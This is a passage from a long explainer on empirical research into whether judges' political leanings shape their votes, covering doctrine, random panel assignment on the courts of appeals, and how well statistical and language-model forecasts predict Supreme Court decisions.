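Attitudinalists reply that judges may agree because they share a preference, since judges of every leaning may find the same practice intolerable. Nearly all of them would reject a rule that excludes women for no reason, for example. Saul Brenner and Theodore Arrington found in 1990 that liberal results outnumbered conservative ones among the Supreme Court's unanimous votes in 33 terms. There is no obvious reason why the law alone would favour one side for decades. Two state supreme courts that decided the same 29 legal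 issues without dissent reached opposite results on 14 of them. So a unanimous ruling is weak evidence that only one answer was available, though it means that the judges' differences in ideology didn't change their votes.

The choice of cases can make ideology seem more influential than it is. Kastellec and Lax used simulations in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics* to show that the Supreme Court's freedom to choose its cases can mislead researchers about whether law constrains the justices. If the Court mostly takes cases on which the law is evenly balanced, its votes will look ideological even if every justice follows the law whenever it is clear.

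Tallies of how each president's appointees have voted on the second Trump administration's policies cover a selected set of disputes, because challengers choose where to sue and the administration chooses which losses to appeal. Many of the votes settle only whether a policy can stay in force while the lawsuit continues. Suppose Republican appointees backed the administration in 90 of 100 such votes and Democratic appointees in 20 of 100. The gap would be real, but it would describe the disputes the two sides chose to fight, and if five judges cast half the votes, it would describe those five more than their party. It would also mix ideology with views on presidential power and perhaps with loyalty to the president who appointed the judge. Comparing Trump's appointees with George W. Bush's in the same cases would help separate these influences.

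#### Doctrine and the room it leaves

Bartels asked whether some legal rules leave justices less room for ideology than others. In free speech law, the Supreme Court applies strict scrutiny to a law that targets what people say. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. A law that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech gets intermediate scrutiny, which carries no presumption for either side. The Court distinguished these two kinds of law in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). For obscenity and other less protected speech, the presumption favours the government.

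Using 4,985 votes in 570 cases from 1953 to 1998, Bartels estimated how steeply the chance of a vote for the speaker rises as justices become more liberal, a slope much like β in Martin and Quinn's model. Before *Grayned*, laws that targeted content divided the justices more than any other kind, with a slope of 6.84. After *Grayned*, the slope was 3.92 under strict scrutiny and 6.60 under intermediate scrutiny. The doctrine seems to have narrowed the disagreement specifically in cases where the Court applied strict scrutiny.

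Ideology still mattered a good deal at 3.92, as an attitudinalist would point out. The justices also decide for themselves whether a law targets content, so their ideology may have some influence at that earlier step. A presumption in the government's favour should have constrained them too, but the figures for the two groups of cases under low scrutiny were 5.58 and 6.50, not reliably different from the figure for intermediate scrutiny. Strict scrutiny might therefore have constrained the justices for some reason besides the strength of its presumption. For the hiring filter, the words "business necessity" put a burden on the employer without specifying how heavy it is. By analogy with the speech cases, they probably leave judges a lot of discretion.

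*Does Legal Doctrine Matter?* (2008), by Michael Bailey and Forrest Maltzman, uses politicians' positions to estimate how justices would vote on policy preferences alone. Presidents and members of Congress often take public positions on the questions in Supreme Court cases, and they have no duty to follow precedent when they do. Many justices departed from this estimate in the directions that legal principles would suggest, such as keeping precedents or deferring to Congress, though the principles that mattered varied from justice to justice. An attitudinalist can object that politicians have voters to please, so their positions are an imperfect measure of sincere preferences.

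#### The dispute over regimes

Mark Richards and Herbert Kritzer argue that a precedent can influence justices by changing which facts they treat as important. They call such a precedent, or a set of related ones, a jurisprudential regime. For example, a ruling might make it crucial whether an employer tested a less discriminatory filter first. Before the ruling, that fact might have been unrelated to the justices' votes. If the ruling creates a regime, both liberal and conservative justices should give the fact more weight afterwards, even if they still disagree about where to draw the line. Richards and Kritzer applied this approach to cases on the separation of church and state in *Jurisprudential Regimes and Supreme Court Decisionmaking* (2003).

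They tested for a regime with the Chow test, a standard check on whether the relationships in a set of data change at a given date. Jeffrey Lax and Kelly Rader objected in *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making* that the test treats every vote as independent, even though the nine justices voting on a case are all responding to the same facts. If the first few cases after a landmark happen to be unusual, dozens of votes may shift together, and the test will count each one as separate evidence of a change in the law.

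Kritzer and Richards, in *Taking and testing jurisprudential regimes seriously*, replied that the Chow test was only part of their evidence. They had also compared the break at each landmark with breaks at other dates, and had required the change in voting to match the change in the law. The comparison with other dates is the more useful safeguard, since unusual cases could produce a false break in any year. Bartels made a similar comparison for *Grayned* and found that the actual date fitted the votes better than any of the five years before or after it, in a model that allowed for correlation between votes in the same case. That makes *Grayned* one of the better candidates for a precedent that changed how justices vote.

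*The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent* examines the Court's opinions and finds that the Court's earlier criticism of a precedent and the precedent's relevance to the case at hand both affected whether the Court later treated it harshly. Segal and Spaeth would presumably answer that the justices who made the earlier criticism had preferences too.

#### An experiment with judges

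Dan Kahan and colleagues avoided the problem of case selection by giving everyone the same cases. For *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016) they recruited 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and asked them to apply statutes to short, politically charged stories. In one, participants decided whether a group had broken a law against littering by leaving water containers in the desert. The researchers varied who the water was for, and in one version it was for migrants who had crossed the border illegally.

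Members of the public interpreted the statutes differently depending on their cultural values, a measure of outlook that overlaps with politics. The judges and lawyers did not, though the law students were nearly as divided as the public. On climate change and marijuana, the judges were divided along the same lines as the public. Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training and experience protect professional judgement, but only when the task calls for legal reasoning.

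This is good evidence that judges can set their politics aside when they read a statute. An attitudinalist would reply that this was easy here because nobody went to jail or lost a job over their answers, the judges knew researchers were watching, and most of them agreed on what the statutes meant. The experiment is less relevant to a question like the hiring filter, where experienced lawyers disagree about the legal materials even apart from politics.

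### Philosophy or preference

Even a perfect link between ideology and votes would not show why judges vote as they do, because presidents choose judges partly for how they read statutes. A textualist applies the ordinary meaning of a statute's words and gives little or no weight to what Congress hoped to achieve. Such a judge may rule for the employer because the statute says only "business necessity", and a judge who simply prefers employers will cast the same vote.

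Views about precedent raise the same difficulty. Clarence Thomas wrote in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that the Court should not uphold precedents that are demonstrably wrong. When Thomas votes to overturn a liberal precedent, he follows his published theory and also reaches a conservative result. Segal and Spaeth's test can't separate the two, because a justice who holds this theory has no reason to start following a precedent he dissented from.

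Cases in which a judge's legal philosophy and political preferences point in opposite directions are more informative. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that Title VII protects gay and transgender employees. Gorsuch, a textualist appointed by Trump, wrote the opinion, and Roberts joined it. Gorsuch reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman attracted to men, has treated him differently because of sex. Textualism probably changed at least one vote, but the three dissenters, who were also conservatives, appealed to the meaning of the text too.

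One such vote proves little about judges in general. A researcher would want many votes, from cases chosen before anyone knew how they would come out. Lawyers who don't know the judges' politics could record what each philosophy requires in each case. The researcher could then check how often judges follow their stated philosophy to results they dislike. If they follow it only to results they like, knowing their philosophy adds nothing to the prediction.

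An experiment like Kahan's could test this on the hiring filter. Half the judges would get the original facts, in which 8 percent of the women and 12 percent of the men pass, and the other half would get the same filter with the sexes reversed. Title VII protects men and women alike, so a judge who is only interpreting the statute has no reason to treat the two versions differently. If liberal judges ruled against the first version more often than the second, or conservative judges did the opposite, their reading of the statute could not explain the difference.

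## How panel composition changes the outcome

Some of the best evidence on judges' politics comes from the way the courts of appeals assign cases. The parties can't choose their judges, and court staff assign most appeals to panels without considering who ought to win. Suppose a circuit assigns 200 sex discrimination appeals by lot. Panels of three Democratic appointees and panels of three Republican appointees will receive, on average, equally strong cases argued by equally good lawyers. If the Democratic panels rule for employees much more often, the merits of the cases can't explain the difference.

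Random assignment gives researchers a natural experiment, which works much like a controlled trial even though nobody set it up as research. Without it, they would have to measure the strength of every case, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Researchers still have to make comparisons within one circuit and period, because employees' lawyers would rather sue in the Ninth Circuit than in the Fifth, and every court's judges and caseload change over time. Recent studies therefore compare panels only with others from the same circuit and year.

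The same design can show whether judges vote differently when they sit with different colleagues, which scholars call a panel effect. The pure attitudinal model predicts no panel effects.

### Areas that divide judges

Richard Revesz treated the assignment of judges to panels as a natural experiment in *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* (1997). The D.C. Circuit hears most challenges to the Environmental Protection Agency's rules. When companies challenged a rule, panels with a Republican majority ruled against the agency more than half the time, compared with less than 15 percent for panels with a Democratic majority. Revesz also found that the ideology of a judge's two colleagues predicted the judge's vote better than the judge's own ideology did.

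In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (2004), Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman extended Revesz's data to 2002 and tested whether the pattern held elsewhere. They collected 4,958 published decisions on subjects they expected to divide the parties. Across these subjects, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51 percent of the time and Republican appointees 38 percent. The panels' decisions differed more than the individual votes did. They took the project further in a 2006 book, *Are Judges Political?*

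| Share of liberal rulings | Three Republican appointees | Two Republican, one Democratic | One Republican, two Democratic | Three Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex discrimination | 31% | 38% | 49% | 75% |
| Disability discrimination | 18% | 27% | 47% | 50% |
| Race discrimination (Title VII) | 43% | 31% | 45% | 56% |
| Affirmative action | 37% | 50% | 83% | 85% |
| Industry challenges to environmental rules | 27% | 55% | 62% | 72% |
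| Abortion | 53% | 51% | 62% | 78% |
| Death penalty | 18% | 22% | 38% | 33% |
| Criminal appeals | 31% | 31% | 40% | 34% |
| Average of all areas studied | 34% | 39% | 50% | 61% |

The sex discrimination row is the closest match for the hiring filter. An employee's chance of winning was 31 percent before three Republican appointees and 75 percent before three Democratic appointees. Republican and Democratic appointees alike voted for the employee 42 percent of the time when they sat with two appointees of the other party. But 470 of the 1,007 cases concerned sexual harassment, and most of the others probably concerned deliberate discrimination. A filter that disadvantages women unintentionally raises a different question, so these rates are only a rough guide.

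The race discrimination cases, which also arose under Title VII, show the risk of reading too much into any one row. Panels of three Republican appointees ruled for Black plaintiffs more often than panels with two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee. Sunstein and colleagues had no good explanation for this, and the overall difference between Republican and Democratic appointees in these cases was small enough to be due to chance.

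The gap between the parties was 27 points in the Ninth Circuit but less than 8 in the Third, Fifth and Seventh. In most circuits, the party of a judge's two colleagues predicted the judge's vote at least as well as the judge's own party did.

Sunstein and colleagues expected Republican and Democratic appointees to vote differently in three areas but found practically no difference: criminal appeals, claims that the government had taken private property without compensation, and claims that Congress had exceeded its power over interstate commerce. In the commerce cases, precedent left little room for disagreement, and appointees of both parties voted to uphold the law at least 95 percent of the time. Many criminal appeals are weak because defendants seldom pay for them and so have little reason not to appeal. However, the criminal sample covered only three circuits and 1,176 decisions, and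 a later study of about 200,000 criminal appeals found a party difference.

In abortion and death penalty cases, by contrast, colleagues hardly affected how judges voted, though Democratic and Republican appointees voted differently. Democratic appointees cast pro-choice votes 68 percent of the time when sitting with two Republican appointees and 73 percent of the time when sitting with two other Democratic appointees. The panel's membership still affected who won, because more votes on one side make a majority more likely. The sample of 101 abortion decisions and 181 death penalty decisions is too small to rule out a modest influence from colleagues.

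### Nearly all appeals

Sunstein and colleagues chose subjects on which they expected judges to disagree. Cohen's *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (2024) covers nearly everything the courts of appeals decided between 1985 and 2020. The 2025 version in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* includes about 640,000 decisions, among them the unpublished ones that settle most appeals but don't bind later panels.

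Most of these cases set a seemingly weaker party against a stronger one, such as an immigrant against the government or an individual against a company. Cohen counted a ruling as favouring the weaker party if that party appealed and won at least a partial reversal or a new hearing, or if the stronger party appealed and the original decision stood. In civil suits between individuals and institutions, such as one brought by a rejected job applicant, the weaker party succeeded in 25 percent of appeals before three Republican appointees and 33 percent before three Democratic appointees. For immigrants, the figures were 10 and 20 percent.

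Across all cases with unequal parties, the published article estimates that replacing one Republican appointee with a Democratic one raises the weaker party's chance of success by 1.2 percentage points. Replacing two raises it by 3.5 points and replacing three by 7.1, from a baseline of about 13 percent. In disputes between parties of similar power, panels with more Democratic appointees were more likely to reverse the trial court.

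Cohen found an association between party and outcome in categories that together contain about 90 percent of appeals, but with so many decisions, statistical tests can detect differences as small as one or two percentage points. If 100 typical appeals between unequal litigants went to panels of three Democratic appointees instead of three Republican appointees, the weaker litigant would win about seven more of them. Party matters in both immigration and contract law, but most appeals in either field would probably come out the same way before any panel.

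The effect is larger, in percentage points, in published decisions. Cohen estimates that the weaker party's chance of winning rises from about 29 to 42 percent in published cases and from about 10 to 15 percent in unpublished ones, a relative increase of nearly half in each. The first appellate ruling on hiring filters would almost certainly be published.

Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec found that Democratic appointees tend to favour the weaker party, but that this tendency largely disappears when a win for that party is coded as conservative, as it is when a taxpayer beats the government. About a fifth of cases are of this kind. Some of the tendency may remain in them, since the result was less clear after Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec corrected for errors in their machine coding.

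#### The trial judge's party

*Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia 2024) tests whether panels reverse trial judges from their own party less often. It uses more than 400,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020, and its 2026 revision finds such a difference only after 2000. In published cases from those later years, panels of three Republican appointees reversed Republican-appointed trial judges about 39 percent of the time and Democratic-appointed ones about 1.3 percentage points more often. Panels of three Democratic appointees reversed both groups more often, about 48 percent of the time for Republican-appointed trial judges and 46 percent for Democratic-appointed ones.

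Replacing the whole panel therefore matters much more than changing the party of the trial judge. The small difference linked to the trial judge's party may not be favouritism, because a trial judge who reads statutes as the panel does will more often write a ruling the panel agrees with. Cohen and Dehejia found the difference strongest in ideological cases, which fits that explanation. The difference also appeared among judges appointed before 2000, so newer and more partisan appointees can't be the only cause.

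#### Published decisions since 1892

Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec measured panel effects over the whole history of the modern courts of appeals. They called a vote aligned if a Democratic appointee voted liberal or a Republican appointee voted conservative. On panels where all three judges came from one party, 56.6 percent of votes were aligned. When the same judges sat on mixed panels, the rate was 2.3 points lower if their party had the majority and 4.8 points lower if they were the only judge from their party.

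These differences are far smaller than those in the contested areas. One can compare them by converting the votes that Sunstein and colleagues reported into the same measure, weighting the two parties equally and leaving out the areas with no party difference.

| Share of votes aligned with the judge's party | Contested areas | All published decisions, 1892–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges from one party | 66.5% | 56.6% |
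| In the majority on a mixed panel | 58% | 54.3% |
| Alone on a mixed panel | 50.5% | 51.8% |

Being outnumbered lowers aligned voting by 16 points in the contested areas and by about 5 overall. The overall figure is smaller partly because it includes bankruptcies, shipping disputes and other cases where judges of both parties usually agree. For example, if a fifth of cases had a 16-point effect and the rest a 2-point effect, the average would be 4.8. Coding errors also make the measured differences smaller than the real ones.

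The overall figure also averages over more than a century. Before about 1960, appointees of the two parties barely differed, and about half of the votes on each kind of panel were aligned. Aligned voting has since risen on all of them, with the largest increase on panels where all three judges are appointees of the same party.

*Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler, 2026) analyses more than 32,000 published decisions from 2017 to 2025. Panels of three Democratic appointees reached conservative results an estimated 46 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for panels with one Republican appointee, 62 percent with two and 68 percent with three. Because this 22-point gap comes from recent published decisions on every subject, it indicates current differences better than the average since 1892.

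Dissents account for little of the aligned voting, because judges seldom write them. Judges on single-party panels dissented from about 2 percent of the rulings that went against their party's usual side, and judges who were alone on a mixed panel dissented from about 5 percent. Lone judges still cast fewer aligned votes because more of their panels' rulings go against their party's usual side, and their extra dissents only partly offset this. The estimates imply that a ruling goes the way a judge's party would usually prefer about 57 percent of the time on a single-party panel and 50 percent of the time when the judge is alone.

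### Why colleagues matter

By the same estimates, lone judges join about 95 percent of the rulings that go against their party's usual side. They may do so because they sincerely agree. A Democratic appointee might convince two Republican colleagues that the hiring filter's maker has to explain why gaps in work history matter, or the two might convince the Democratic appointee that the correlation is enough. When two colleagues agree, a judge also has some reason to think they are right. If persuasion is the main cause, it should work in both directions and be weakest where judges already have firm convictions.

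Judges may also go along with their colleagues because dissenting isn't worth the trouble. A dissent takes time to write, can strain relations with colleagues the judge will work with for decades, and rarely changes the result. Joshua Fischman built this idea into a formal model of consensus voting in 2011. In a simple version, a judge dissents only if the strength of the disagreement outweighs the burden of dissenting. Suppose ten judges, each the only one on a panel who disagrees, have disagreements with strengths from 1 to 10, and the burden of dissenting is 7. The three with strengths of 8, 9 and 10 will dissent, and the other seven will vote with their colleagues despite disagreeing.

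Abortion and the death penalty fit both explanations, because judges with firm convictions are harder to persuade and more willing to go to the trouble of dissenting. The explanations differ more clearly on whether the panel's decision can change. Persuasion can change it, but a judge who gives in to avoid writing a dissent would have been outvoted anyway, so only the recorded vote changes.

Sunstein and colleagues tried to find out whether colleagues affect decisions by calculating what would happen if judges ignored one another. If three judges have chances a, b and c of voting liberal and vote independently, the chance of a liberal majority is

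ab + ac + bc − 2abc

In the areas where panels differed, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 50 percent. Under majority voting alone, those rates would produce a 23-point gap in liberal outcomes between all-Republican and all-Democratic panels. The actual gap was 35 points, so the study concluded that something besides majority voting affected the outcomes.

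The recorded voting rates include votes by judges who went along with their colleagues, so they probably understate how far Republican and Democratic appointees differ in private. If Republican appointees privately favoured the liberal side 36 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 60 percent, majority voting alone would produce results close to the actual ones.

| Share of liberal rulings | Three Republican appointees | Two Republican, one Democratic | One Republican, two Democratic | Three Democratic appointees |
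|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 29% | 36% | 49% | 64% |
| Calculated from recorded votes (34% and 50%) | 27% | 34% | 42% | 50% |
| Calculated from assumed private views (36% and 60%) | 30% | 41% | 53% | 65% |

Reluctance to dissent could therefore explain most of the pattern, even if no judge ever changed a colleague's mind. The calculation treats every case as equally strong, which is false, so it shows only that the explanation is possible.

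For single-party panels, Sunstein and colleagues preferred an explanation based on group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. Juries inclined to punish a defendant, for example, often award higher damages than their median member first proposed. Three Republican appointees who doubt a discrimination claim may think of many reasons to reject it and few to accept it. One objection is that no panel lacks arguments, because the employee's lawyer will supply the missing reasons. Sunstein and colleagues reply that lawyers make the same arguments to every panel, so the arguments can't explain why panels differ. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection.

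#### Exposing a disregard for precedent

Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller suggested in 1998 that a judge outnumbered on a panel can act as a whistleblower. If the other two judges want to ignore a binding precedent, the third can threaten to say so in a dissent, which might lead to review by the full court or the Supreme Court. They tested this on the *Chevron* rule, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

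One study looked at cases in which Republican appointees would probably dislike the agency's reading of the law. Sunstein and colleagues report that panels of three Republican appointees rejected that reading 67 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for panels of two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee. Majority voting alone can't easily explain so large a drop. For a panel of three independent judges to reject 67 percent of readings, each judge must favour rejection about 61 or 62 percent of the time. Two such judges would both vote to reject 38 percent of the time, which is enough to decide the case even if the third judge always sided with the agency. The Democratic appointee must therefore either have voted for the agency every time or have changed a colleague's vote.

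This is the clearest sign in these studies that a lone judge can change a decision, though Judge Patricia Wald of the D.C. Circuit objected that the sample was very small. The mechanism also requires a precedent that the majority might otherwise ignore. No appellate precedent governs the hiring filter, so a lone judge could cite only older decisions on employment tests, which the majority could distinguish fairly easily.

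#### Looking to the courts above

In *Hierarchical and Collegial Politics on the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2011), Jonathan Kastellec added higher courts to the explanation, arguing that a threat to dissent has more force if the Supreme Court is likely to side with the dissenter. Republican appointees have held a majority on the Court since the early 1970s, so a lone Republican appointee on an appeals panel should have more influence than a lone Democratic appointee.

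Cohen's data from 1985 to 2020 fit this prediction. Adding one Democratic appointee to an otherwise Republican panel raised the weaker party's success rate only from 15 to 16 percent, while adding one Republican appointee to an otherwise Democratic panel lowered it from 20 to 17 percent. The published decisions from 2017 to 2025 don't fit it, because a lone Republican appointee raised the rate of conservative results by 6.6 points and a lone Democratic appointee lowered it by nearly as much. If fear of the Supreme Court were a major cause, the difference between the two effects should have grown as that court became more conservative. But the two studies measure outcomes differently, so the contrast isn't decisive.

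Trump's appointees provide another test of whether a credible threat to dissent wins concessions, because they are more willing than other Republican appointees to dissent from liberal majorities. When they sit with two Democratic appointees, they cast conservative votes about 3 to 4 percentage points more often than other Republican appointees do. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler found no reliable difference in results between panels with Trump's appointees and panels with other Republican appointees, but their margin of error does not rule out an effect of a few points.

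The concessions may instead be in the written opinions. For example, a lone judge might persuade the panel to rule more narrowly against the filter, but studies that count only who won would show no influence.

### How good is the experiment?

In *Randomness Reconsidered* (2010), Matthew Hall questioned the assumption of random assignment. Chilton and Levy found departures from chance that affected the ideological balance of panels. Cohen is a little too reassuring in treating such departures as small and unrelated to the questions researchers study.

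Chilton and Levy tested which judges sit together, but the natural experiment depends mainly on which cases each panel receives. Suppose a court always schedules two particular Republican appointees in the same week because of their holidays. The court will have more Republican-majority panels than chance would produce, but if staff then assign cases without looking at the judges, those panels will still receive typical cases. The comparison would fail if staff sent difficult civil rights appeals to judges they thought suited to handle them.

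The available checks show little sign of that. Fischman concluded in 2011 that the characteristics of the cases a panel received were independent of its judges' preferences. In an earlier version of their study, Cohen and Dehejia compared the cases and trial judges that different kinds of panel reviewed and found one reliable difference in 33 comparisons, no more than chance would produce. Such checks can't cover how strong the appeal was, because they are limited to what court records contain, such as the type of case and the trial judge's age.

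Publication is probably a bigger problem, because a panel decides whether to publish after it has the case. Suppose two kinds of panel each receive 100 identical appeals and reverse 20 of them. Both publish all 20 reversals, but the first also publishes 20 of the decisions it affirms and the second publishes 60. In the published opinions, the first will appear to reverse half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The studies of contested areas and of all published decisions since 1892 both have this weakness. Cohen included unpublished decisions and still found an association, so publication can't have created the whole pattern. But it may have made the differences in published cases look larger or smaller than they are.

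#### Collegiality or politics?

Harry Edwards, a former chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, rejected the conclusions of this research. He argued that judges on a panel listen to one another, test their first impressions and usually settle on what the law requires, and that scholars were mistaking this deliberation for politics. In later work, he and Michael Livermore added that the studies left out the case record, the applicable law, precedent and the judges' deliberations, which they considered the most important influences on a ruling. Edwards also pointed out that panels are nearly always unanimous.

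Random assignment answers much of the complaint that these studies omit other influences on rulings. Strong and weak records reach every kind of panel at about the same rate, so they can't explain why the panels' decisions differ on average. Deliberation is different because it happens after assignment and is one way a panel's membership could affect its ruling. A study that controlled for it would remove part of the effect it was trying to measure.

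Cohen found that panels with more Democratic appointees ruled for the weaker party more often even among unanimous decisions, which made up about 97 percent of the data. If unanimity meant that the law left only one answer, unanimous Democratic and Republican panels should have ruled for the weaker party equally often.

Edwards is probably right that deliberation moves votes, and the voting data don't show that judges who change their minds do so for political reasons. Revesz replied in *Ideology, Collegiality, and the D.C. Circuit* (1999), returning to the gap between Republican and Democratic majorities in the environmental cases. Deliberation can explain why a lone Republican appointee agrees with two Democratic ones, but not, by itself, why companies won more than half of their challenges before Republican-majority panels and less than 15 percent before Democratic-majority panels.

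## How much knowing the judges improves a forecast

Real differences between panels can be of little use to a forecaster. In Cohen's data on appeals between unequal parties, the weaker party's success rate ranged from 15 to 20 percent, depending on the panel. Someone who always predicts that the weaker party will lose will be right in about 83 percent of these appeals. Knowing who sits on the panel won't change any of those predictions, because the weaker party is likely to lose before every panel.

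Panel composition matters more in the sex discrimination cases that Sunstein and colleagues collected. Suppose a large court has the same success rates as in those cases, is evenly divided between the two parties' appointees and draws its panels at random. Always predicting a win for the employer would be right in 54 percent of cases. Predicting a win for the employee when all three judges are Democratic appointees, the only panels where employees usually won, would raise that to 60 percent. The gain is modest because three-quarters of the panels would be mixed.

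### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right, treats a forecast of 51 percent and one of 99 percent as the same bet. The Brier score takes the stated probability into account. It is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

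The two examples then look like this, for a forecaster who knows the subject of the case and nothing else about it:

| | Accuracy without the panel | Accuracy with the panel | Brier without | Brier with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All appeals between unequal parties | 83% | 83% | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Sex discrimination appeals | 54% | 60% | 0.248 | 0.232 |

Knowing the panel reduces the error by about 6 percent in the sex discrimination cases and by just over 0.1 percent across all the appeals.

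Forecasts also need to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. But calibration isn't enough by itself, because someone who gave every employee before this imaginary court a 46 percent chance would be well calibrated but couldn't tell any particular employee anything useful.

A researcher can measure what knowing the judges adds by training the same model with and without information about them, then scoring both versions on cases decided after the ones used for training. Both versions should also have to beat a simple base-rate prediction. For the Supreme Court, the usual one is that the Court will reverse, since the justices seldom take a case just to affirm the lower court.

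A forecast must use only information available before the ruling. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) gives an example of leakage from France's Court of Cassation, which introduces a party's argument with one stock phrase when it will reject the appeal and another when it will overturn the decision below. Models trained on the text of these judgments have reached 98.6 percent accuracy, probably by detecting those phrases. Publishing a forecast before the ruling prevents this problem. *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (National Law Review, 2026) did this with three commercial legal AI products' simulations of the Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone location records, but one case is too few to tell whether a correct forecast reflects skill or luck.

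### A model of nine justices

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained an open-weight language model on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the October 2024 term. For each case, the model received the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, but no press commentary. The model learned how each justice tended to vote in different kinds of cases and estimated the probability that each would vote to reverse.

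The test covered 56 cases and 501 votes. Stiglitz also ran an older algorithm by Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman on the same term, and compared the results with those of FantasySCOTUS, a league in which people predict the Court's decisions.

| October 2024 term | Votes predicted correctly | Cases predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Katz and colleagues' algorithm, using only what is known at argument | 68% | 73% |
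| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 81% | 76% |

The players could read commentary and change their predictions until the day of the decision, so they had more information than the model did. Their task may also be getting easier. The league's founder wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that fewer votes are uncertain since the newest justices joined.

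The model predicted 46 of the 56 cases correctly, and always predicting reversal would have been right in 41. The two methods differed only in the nine cases where the model predicted that the Court would affirm, and the model was right in seven of those. Random guessing would get at least seven of nine right about one time in eleven. The model's advantage is probably real, but it could easily look larger or smaller in another term.

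The model's Brier score on votes was 0.17, where lower is better. Giving every vote a 65 percent chance of reversal scores about 0.23, so the model reduced the error by about a quarter. Stiglitz compares the model with a forecaster who is always certain of a reversal and scores 0.35, which makes the reduction about half, but nobody who knew the Court's record would be certain. For whole cases, the model scored 0.16, compared with 0.20 for giving every case the same chance of reversal. The model was also fairly well calibrated. When Stiglitz sorted its vote forecasts into ten groups by probability, the forecasts differed from the actual rates by about six percentage points on average.

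#### The predictable cases of June

The Court tends to release its most controversial decisions in June, at the end of its term. The model predicted 90 percent of the June cases correctly, compared with 67 percent of those decided from March to May. It predicted 86 percent of the votes correctly in six-to-three decisions, but only 66 percent in seven-to-two decisions. Stiglitz attributes this to the familiar ideological divisions in many six-to-three cases. The justices are harder to predict when a technical question leaves them without firm views, or when they settle a heated dispute on procedural grounds.

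Knowing the justices' ideology seems to help most in the cases that attract the most attention. A forecaster can't fully exploit this, because nobody knows for certain beforehand when the Court will release a decision or how the votes will divide. If a forecaster mistakes a technical case for an ideological one, knowing the justices' politics may make the forecast worse.

The model made one such mistake in *Thompson v. United States*, where the Court held that a law against "false" statements to a federal agency did not cover statements that were misleading but true. The model had forecast that Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, presumably because they usually side with prosecutors, but both voted to reverse. Stiglitz suggests that their textualism outweighed their general scepticism of criminal defendants.

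The opposite happened in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a case about a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Conservative justices have often used the First Amendment to strike down regulations, and the model predicted that Alito and Thomas would do so again, but they voted to uphold the law.

The model predicted 86 percent of the votes of Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, the two most liberal justices, but only 70 percent of Thomas's and 67 percent of Alito's, even though Thomas and Alito also have strong ideologies. With about 56 votes per justice, some of this difference may be chance.

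#### What the test left in

To measure how much oral argument helps, Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without it. Accuracy fell from 74 to 70 percent on votes and from 82 to 71 percent on cases. Both versions included the identity of the voting justice, so neither comparison measures what knowing the justices adds. Measuring that would require a third version, trained on the same cases without the justices' names or anything else that identifies them.

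The version without oral argument suggests that knowing the judges may do little to improve forecasts of who wins. It had the briefs and what it had learned about the nine justices over as many as fourteen terms, yet it picked one fewer winner than a rule of always predicting reversal. It did beat that rule by five points on votes, so the information had some value. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because oral argument also carries information about the judges. The full model used records of which justice questioned which side and how critically, and its accuracy rose by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Neil Gorsuch but hardly at all for Alito, Thomas, Amy Coney Barrett and Brett Kavanaugh.

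Studies of the Supreme Court are also of limited use to a company waiting for an appeals panel. The Court's recent base rate already reflects its nine justices, whereas the announcement of an appeals panel is new information. Knowing the judges could improve a forecast more in a court of appeals than at the Supreme Court, or less if most appeals are easy. Running Stiglitz's model with and without the names of appeals judges would be a good way to find out.

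### Language models and party lines

A general-purpose language model's ordinary training data includes a great deal about the justices. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every case argued in the October 2025 term. All four models were released before the term began, so its decisions can't have been in their original training data.

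The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than from analyzing the case. They also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical grounds.

A forecaster can score respectably without reading anything. Suppose the Court decides ten cases in a term. Four split six to three, with the conservatives winning, three are unanimous for the conservative side, and three are unanimous for the liberal side. A forecaster who predicts a six-to-three conservative victory every time will get all nine votes right in each split case, six in each unanimous conservative case and three in each unanimous liberal one. That comes to 63 of 90 votes, or 70 percent, and seven of the ten winners. The forecaster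 will also have predicted ten ideological splits when there were four.

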